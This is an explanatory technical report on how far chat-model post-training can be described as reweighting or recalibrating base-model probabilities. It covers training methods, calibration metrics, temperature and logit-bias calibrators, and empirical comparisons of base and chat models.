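# How much of chat model alignment is a recalibration of base model outputs

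## Base models, chat models and calibration

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT train the model in two phases. In the first, they train it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in web pages, books, code and other documents totaling trillions of tokens. This produces a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the base model further, often in several rounds with different methods, to turn it into a chat model, which answers users as an assistant would.

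The base and chat models use largely the same tokens, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare their probabilities. Such comparisons raise the questions of how large the change is and whether a much simpler operation on the base model would have had the same effect.

### Predicting the next token

At each step a language model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes it, the loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

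$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This loop does not guarantee that a question will get an answer. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while a chat model replies that the capital is Paris. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) reports that untuned models tend to repeat a question, add more questions, supply related background, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully.

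A base model's output often contains the right answer along with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush". It then mentioned the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, and produced a lot of stray text from web pages.

### Logits, softmax and sampling

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its output layer, the last matrix in the network, gives each token a raw score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function exponentiates each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

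$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a greedy decoder selects the most probable token, so here it would write "cat" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it would write "ball" about one time in four.

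During training, the document supplies the correct next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In this example, the loss is 0.42 if the next token is "cat" and 2.31 if it is "car". Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all the text. Researchers call this quantity the cross-entropy loss or the negative log-likelihood.

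### From base model to chat model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its data are prompts paired with good answers, which people write or another model generates. Developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The loss is the next-token loss again, with one difference: it counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce replies and does not learn to predict users' questions. For a prompt $x$ and a model answer $y^\star$,

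$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,\,y^\star_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities of the model in training.

SFT provides examples to imitate but doesn't show what a worse answer looks like. Preference tuning adds this information through pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement about which is better from a person or, often nowadays, another AI model. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by Lambert (2026), gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer reports that the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing, and the other begins with people building a special rocket. The judgement applies to the whole answer, whereas SFT works one token at a time.

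Developers have two common ways of using such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they first train a reward model, typically a language model refitted to output a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$. Its loss on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins. A lead of one point for the chosen answer gives a loss of 0.31, and a deficit of one point gives 1.31. The language model then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to increase

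$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, which is normally the model as SFT left it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outputs,

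$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if $P$ can produce an output to which $Q$ gives zero probability. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. If $P$ is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and $Q$ is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 from $P$ to $Q$ and 0.51 from $Q$ to $P$, using natural logarithms.

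Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, training the language model on the pairs themselves. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_c)}{\rho(y_r)}\right)$$

which gets smaller as the ratio for the chosen answer pulls ahead of the ratio for the rejected one. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, accordingly treats RLHF and DPO as different solutions to one problem.

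Recent models are also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Code must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the successful ones. In one widely used version, which Song describes, each attempt is weighted by how it compares with the average of its group. If every attempt in a group fails or every one succeeds, the comparison gives no direction for an update, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Lambert reports that many also drop the KL penalty, which lets the model move further from where it began.

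The amounts of data have changed widely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the SFT-then-RLHF recipe standard, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 verifiable prompts. The order of the steps varies too. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, had a large SFT round between two rounds of reinforcement learning, and several laboratories in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of several training runs, and two chat models can differ from their base models for different reasons.

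### Calibration

Softmax always delivers numbers that look like probabilities. Whether they deserve the name is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definitions that most later work uses. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Given 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, a well-calibrated classifier should get 80 right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

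$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y}=Y\mid \hat{P}=p\big)=p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

In practice, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and work out the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ counting in proportion to its share of the $n$ predictions:

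$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions, five of them with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.5.

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each bin holds half the questions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. On the reliability diagram, the model falls below the diagonal at 0.9, where it is overconfident, and above it at 0.5, where it is underconfident. The calculation needs bins because the average confidence and the accuracy over all ten questions are both 0.7, so the two errors would otherwise cancel. A real measurement would need far more than ten questions. A low ECE also does not prove that a model is useful. A model that answered the same seven questions correctly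 but gave a confidence of 0.7 on all ten would have an ECE of zero, and its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

A model can become more accurate during training while its calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but much more overconfident. In one training run, the 110-layer classifier's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

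The next-token loss pushes a model toward calibration, because its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. For a base model, the "true" probabilities are those of the text it learned from, and matching them token by token would not obviously make the model well calibrated about facts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers evidence that it largely does. The paper examines the meaning of whole answers to open-ended questions and finds base models remarkably well calibrated. Chat models often lose some of this calibration.

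Engineers usually correct a badly calibrated classifier by fitting a small adjustment to its outputs, called a post-hoc calibrator, on held-out data rather than retraining it. Here, "recalibration" has a broader meaning: any simple adjustment of this kind to a trained model's probabilities, whether or not it brings confidence closer to accuracy.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and a narrower question

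In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a well-known version of the idea that post-training changes rather little. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model, and supported this with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

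Lambert thinks the hypothesis gets some intuitions right but is wrong in the big picture. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out full chains of reasoning and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Lambert thinks post-training mostly extracts abilities that the base model already has, though according to the textbook even this probably holds only for lighter recipes and not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. One of the textbook's examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. This large gain does not show whether the model became better at using old abilities or acquired new ones, since either would raise the score.

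The dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis is partly due to its wording. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters could cite how few examples tuning needs, how few parameters it must change, or the success of a well-designed prompt. Critics could reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which is compatible with the supporters' evidence.

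We can avoid most of these terms by asking a narrower question, which is whether simple weights could turn the base model's output probabilities into the chat model's. We leave the base model unchanged, multiply the probability of each possible output by a positive weight, and rescale so that the total is one again. In the example of the dog, doubling the weight of "ball" changes the probabilities of "cat", "ball" and "car" from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. The answer depends on what counts as simple. A separate weight for every token in every possible context could reproduce nearly any model, but the list of weights would be as complicated as the model it copied. A single number, or one fixed weight per token, holds too little information to encode much of a new skill.

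The answer therefore bears on where a model's abilities come from. If simple weights come close to the chat model, the base model must already have given a fair amount of probability to most of what the chat model writes, so those abilities come from pre-training. Where simple weights fail, developers can see what post-training has added and get some idea of what more of it could add to the same base model. The answer also matters to anyone who relies on a chat model's confidence. If post-training distorts well-calibrated probabilities in a simple and known way, a simple correction might restore them, but if the distortion depends on the context in a complicated way, users have much less reason to trust a corrected figure.

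## What it means to reweight a model's outputs

For an input $x$ and a possible output $y$, write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to $y$. With a positive weight $w(x,y)$ for each output, the reweighted probability is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')$$

The output $y$ can be a single token, in which case $x$ includes everything written so far, or it can be a whole answer. In this report, "weight" means the multiplier $w$, and "parameters" means the numbers inside the network, which many papers also call weights.

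Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles $Z$ as well. Multiplying a token's probability by $w$ is the same as adding $\log w$ to its logit, so a weight of 2 raises the logit by 0.69. Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting, since they usually write the weight as the exponential of some score. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid x)}{q(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}+\log\frac{w(x,a)}{w(x,b)}$$

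The log-odds of one output against another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. $Z$ cancels in this equation, so the equation is convenient for testing a proposed set of weights against two real models.

### Calibrators as reweightings

The usual post-hoc calibrators all have this form. They go back to Platt (1999), who worked with support vector machines, which are classifiers that output a score rather than a probability. Platt trained the classifier, kept it fixed, and fitted a sigmoid to its scores. A score $z$ becomes the probability $\sigma(az+b)$, where $a$ scales the scores and $b$ shifts them.

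Guo and colleagues extended this to classifiers with many classes. Their matrix scaling replaces the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, where $W$ is a square matrix and $b$ holds one offset per class. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of $W$, so each class has its own scale and offset. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) added a version with a single temperature and a separate offset for each class, which reduces to Platt's method when there are two classes. They developed it for label shift, a change in how common each class is, which calls for a fixed weight per class.

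In each case the weight on class $i$ is the exponential of the new logit minus the old one. Leaving out factors common to all classes, this gives:

| Calibrator | New logit | Weight | Numbers to fit for $K$ classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $z_i/T$ | $p_i^{1/T-1}$ | 1 |
| Temperature and offsets | $z_i/T+b_i$ | $p_i^{1/T-1}e^{b_i}$ | $K+1$ |
| Vector scaling | $W_iz_i+b_i$ | $e^{(W_i-1)z_i+b_i}$ | $2K$ |
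| Matrix scaling | $\sum_j W_{ij}z_j+b_i$ | $e^{\sum_j W_{ij}z_j+b_i-z_i}$ | $K^2+K$ |

The weight for temperature is a power of the class's own probability. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that one can therefore apply a temperature without seeing the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted this exponent to forecasts of yes-or-no events to test their calibration. A calibrated forecaster would get an exponent of 1, while an exponent below 1 means that the "probabilities vary too much", in Cox's words.

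Fitting more numbers does not always give a better result. The overconfident 110-layer image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied had 100 classes and an ECE of 16.5%. A single temperature reduced this to 1.3%, and vector scaling did about as well, but matrix scaling, which fit 10,100 numbers on a small validation set, increased it to 25.5%. The scales that vector scaling learned were nearly all equal, so it was more or less equivalent to a single temperature. But Alexandari and colleagues found that on a ten-class image task, a temperature alone left the average predicted share of each class different from its true share, and offsets corrected much of this. ECE can miss such a bias because it uses only the confidence in the predicted class.

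For a language model, the classes are the tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, temperature scaling still has one parameter, but matrix scaling has over 16 billion, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of that size. So an adjustment that has the form of a calibrator is not necessarily simple.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 in some context. The table shows what happens under a temperature of 2, and under an offset of +2 on token C.

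| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Offset of +2 on C | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |

If the weight of A is set to 1, the temperature gives A, B and C weights of 1, 1.65 and 2.72. This raises the probability of less likely tokens relative to more likely ones, but never changes their ranking. The offset gives weights of 1, 1 and 7.39, which makes C, the least likely token in the base model, as likely as A, the most likely. A slightly larger offset would make C the most likely. The ratio of A's probability to B's is still 2.72, as in the base model, because the offset gives both the same weight.

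In a second context, the logits are 5, 1 and 0, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.976 and C a probability of 0.007. The same offset raises C to 0.047, and A remains far ahead. The offset lowers the log-odds of A against C by 2 in both contexts, whereas the temperature halves them, from 2 to 1 in the first context and from 5 to 2.5 in the second.

### Why any chat model is a reweighted base model

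If we allow any weights at all, the claim that a chat model is a reweighted base model is true but empty. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, note that a softmax model gives some probability to every token in every context. We can then always divide the chat model's probability by the base model's and use the result as the weight:

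$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Multiplying $p$ by this weight gives $q$, with $Z=1$. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) uses this identity to describe any fine-tuned model as its starting model times an exponential. In practice, the identity fails only when sampling software discards unlikely tokens, because no weight can restore a probability of zero.

Following what training does leads to the same conclusion. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters, which shifts the logits, which in turn changes the probabilities. Adding the same shift to the original logits reproduces the tuned model's probabilities exactly. But the shift can be different in every context, so this description fits every possible training run.

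The identity holds even for unrelated models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any language model counts as a reward-tuned version of any other, with the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities as the reward. They computed this reward for small chat models from two companies, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", with only a formatting mark below it.

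The raw ratios were not much use for this purpose because the largest ones often belonged to junk tokens that neither model would write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. Anyone who tries to infer what post-training did from the ratio of a chat model's probabilities to its base model's has the same problem.

Reweighting can turn one model into another even if the first contributes nothing. For example, suppose an untrained model gives each of 128,000 tokens the same probability in every context. Multiplying each token's probability by a weight equal to 128,000 times the chat model's probability for that token produces the chat model. All the information about language comes from the weights.

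### From one number to any function

The claim acquires content once we restrict the weights so that some chat models would fail the test. The possible restrictions run from severe to none:

| Kind of weight | Form of $w(x,y)$ | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | $p(y\mid x)^{1/T-1}$ | One number for the whole model |
| A fixed weight per token | $e^{b_y}$ | One number per token, the same in every context |
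| A weight computed simply from context | $e^{f(x,y)}$, with $f$ a simple function | The rule $f$ |
| A weight set by a reward on the whole answer | $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ | The reward $r$ and the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty |
| Any function | $q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$ | Everything |

These kinds of reweighting are ordered by flexibility, but a more flexible kind does not always include the less flexible ones. For instance, fixed token weights cannot reproduce the effect of a temperature. In the three-token example, the temperature weighted C over A by a factor of 2.72 in the first context and would weight it by 12.2 in the second, while a fixed weight has to be the same in both. Vector scaling includes both temperature and fixed token weights as special cases. Matrix scaling belongs with the weights computed from context, because each new logit depends on all the old ones, and applying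 it amounts to retraining the output layer.

People can disagree about what counts as a simple function of context and what counts as a reward. If the reward may be any function of the prompt and the answer, the fourth row, like the fifth, rules nothing out, which the comparison between Gemma and Llama is meant to show. Requiring a reward that a small model could learn, or that people could state in a few rules, is a real restriction.

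### What one temperature predicts

If a chat model were its base model at a different temperature, every log-odds would change in the same proportion:

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid x)}{q(b\mid x)}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}$$

Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so the base model's ranking of the tokens would stay the same, and greedy decoding would produce the same text with either model. One context in which the two models have different top tokens is enough to refute the strict form of the hypothesis. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report such cases in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, where base models and their post-trained versions sometimes choose different answers to the same multiple-choice question.

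Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature is the only linear calibrator, of the form $Wz+b$, that preserves the top token for every possible set of logits. A calibrator that does this must multiply all logits by the same positive number, apart from adding a common amount to each, which softmax ignores. They also interpret temperature geometrically, as moving a distribution to the nearest one, measured by KL divergence, that has a chosen amount of uncertainty.

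The guarantee about top choices applies to single tokens but not to whole answers. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one. The most probable complete answer is the one that begins with B, at 40%, compared with 6% for each of the others. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 at each token, as all ordinary software does, raises the share of answers beginning with A from 60% to 69%. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of complete answers lowers that share from 60% to 18%. Mattei and Loureiro explain that the second calculation is infeasible for real models because it requires a sum over every possible text. They also construct a toy model in which raising the per-token temperature sometimes makes the text as a whole less varied.

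### What fixed token weights predict

With one fixed weight $e^{b_y}$ per token, the log-odds of two tokens change by the same amount in every context:

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid x)}{q(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}+b_a-b_b$$

Anyone with both models' probabilities can check this by plotting their log-odds for a chosen pair of tokens, with the base model's on the horizontal axis, the chat model's on the vertical axis, and one point per context. If the weights are fixed, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1, above or below the diagonal. If the reweighting is a temperature change, they fall on a line through the origin with a slope of $1/T$. If they scatter widely around any line, the weights must depend on the context in some further way.

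*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found a constant shift of roughly this kind in an experiment on how hints sway a model. The researchers gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", and sampled each model's final answer hundreds of times. They fitted a line relating the suggested answer's log-odds with the hint to its log-odds without it, and the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model and every source of the hint. The hint also left the ratios among the other answers nearly unchanged. Reweighting only the suggested answer, with a weight fitted separately to each question, removed 95–99% of the KL divergence between the answers with and without the hint.

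However, the size of the shift varied considerably from question to question. When the researchers predicted held-out answers for one of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B, a single shift per source left an average divergence of 0.057. Adding a term for how easily the model is swayed on each question reduced this to 0.015. A fixed weight therefore describes the average effect well but is less accurate for individual questions. The experiment compares a model's final answers, not its tokens, under two prompts, so it only illustrates the pattern to look for between a base model and a chat model.

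Several companies let customers reweight a model's tokens by adding a fixed "logit bias" of their choosing. Cohen and colleagues tested how much a single set of such offsets, applied at every step, could improve a model's answers. They learned the offsets from sampled answers and their scores. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already a chat model, the offsets raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. They mainly promoted layout, digits and a stop signal, and discouraged restating the question. When the researchers rewarded brevity instead, the offsets cut the average answer from 941 to 864 tokens, while reinforcement learning on a small set of added parameters cut it to 466. Their explanation is that fixed offsets can match the best reward-based weights only if the ideal correction favours the same tokens by the same amounts in every context. That condition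 is plausible for formatting but not for choosing the next step of a proof.

### Two meanings of recalibration

A change to a model's outputs has the form of a recalibration if a simple calibrator's formula could have produced it. It has the effect of a recalibration if it brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

Temperature scaling can easily fail to improve a model's calibration. For example, a model might answer two-option questions with a confidence of 0.7 and be right 70% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises its confidence to 0.84 but doesn't change its answers or accuracy, so the calibrated model becomes overconfident. Something similar can happen whenever a user turns down an assistant's temperature. Mattei and Loureiro observe that people who use temperature with language models mostly set it by hand to control how varied the text is, rather than fitting it to data.

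A theorem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* connects the two meanings. It groups a model's possible answers to a question by meaning, and defines the model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. The theorem concerns reweightings that multiply the probability of every answer in this group by a factor that depends only on the confidence. The confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such reweighting would lower the model's average loss. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, giving less weight to the most likely group in those cases could lower its loss. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise this loss, so they push the model towards making such corrections itself.

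Preference tuning and RLVR maximise a reward, which can make a model less calibrated. Suppose that, on the two-option questions above, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is right 58% of the time if it samples its answers at 70% and 30%, but 70% of the time if it always gives the more likely answer. Unless it can learn to tell when its more likely answer is wrong, it earns the most by putting all its probability on that answer for every question, and only the KL penalty, where there is one, discourages this. The resulting change could have exactly the form of a temperature below 1 and would still ruin the model's calibration.

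Measurements fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares the base version of Mistral 7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version with DPO added on top of that. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Luo and colleagues found that post-trained models from several families were overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Gemma 3 12B Instruct had an average ECE of 23.7%. These results concern the effect of post-training but don't show what form that effect takes, because either a single temperature or weights that differ from one question to the next can make a model overconfident.

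## Can one temperature explain the difference?

The simplest possibility is that a chat model is its base model at a lower temperature, which would keep the ranking of options the same but raise confidence in the top one. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer's letter.

### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities when the questions came with lettered options. An assistant that Anthropic had made from these models with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three different evaluations.

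If RLHF had only sharpened the model, it would have multiplied every log-odds by 2.5. On a two-option question, 60% confidence in the base model would become 73% in the assistant, and 70% would become 89%. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result from earlier work, in which an RLHF model scored much like a plain language model at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias. But they call their own result a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

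OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same loss of calibration in reliability diagrams for part of MMLU. The base model lies close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model is clearly off it. On the multiple-choice parts of various exams, the two versions of GPT-4 were equally accurate on average, as they would be if only the temperature had changed. But post-training greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and sharpening alone would be unlikely to do that.

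Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense repeated the comparison on six newer model pairs in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They gave both models in each pair the same MMLU prompt, without a chat template, and computed the ECE from the probabilities of all four options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
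|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 6.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 10.3 | 22.3 |

On average, ECE rose by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. A temperature could account for the rise in ECE but not for any of the rise in accuracy, because it never changes which letter is most probable. Gemma 3 4B must have changed its answer to at least 7.5% of the questions, and to more if it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The strict form of the hypothesis is therefore false for all six pairs. It could still be a good approximation, so we need to know why post-training makes models overconfident and how much of that overconfidence a temperature can correct.

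### Why the next-token loss produces calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* bases its explanation on the theorem from the previous section. The theorem groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A model is perfectly calibrated for such a grouping if and only if no reweighting of its largest group would lower its loss, where the weight depends only on the model's confidence.

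To see why, take all the questions on which the model's confidence is $c$, and let $a$ be the share that it gets right. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, and then rescaling, changes the average loss on these questions by

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big)-a\,\tau$$

The logarithm is the loss added by rescaling, and $a\tau$ is the loss removed on questions whose correct answer is in the largest group. At $\tau=0$ the curve's slope is $c-a$. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $\tau$ in the right direction lowers the loss. For a model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, the best weight is 0.64, which brings its confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per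 question.

The researchers next assume that pre-training has already found any easily learned change that would lower the network's loss. The idea comes from earlier theoretical work, which proves only weaker versions of it. The assumption would explain why base language models are better calibrated than the image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train classifiers often keep training because accuracy is still improving.

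It remains to say which reweightings are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the change over its tokens. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if a given token comes next. The reweighted model then multiplies that token's probability by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and rescales. A token that commits the answer to Paris has $g=1$ and gets the full weight $e^{\tau}$, while a token that rules Paris out gets a weight of 1. To apply this rule, the network needs an estimate of $g$ at every step, and an estimate of $c$ before it has written anything. Both are plausible for a question about a capital city. They are much less plausible for a problem that takes a page of working, where the final answer depends on steps that the model has yet to write.

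The same argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, at least for questions that resemble the fine-tuning data. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR could also be calibrated, but the theory does not predict that they will be.

Some of these methods encourage overconfidence. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would split the two answers' combined probability 70 to 30. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference tuning typically pushes the preferred answer's share well beyond that. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most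 benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model trained to do well on them should always guess.

### Testing the theory

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports over 650 evaluations of base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four open-ended datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts chosen to be difficult (SimpleQA). Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. A program or a second language model then reduced each answer to its core and grouped the results. The paper uses the share of the 50 answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final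 answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models with less than a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. The comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B comes closest to isolating the cause, because calibration did not worsen seriously until the DPO step, which is also when training stopped using the next-token loss.

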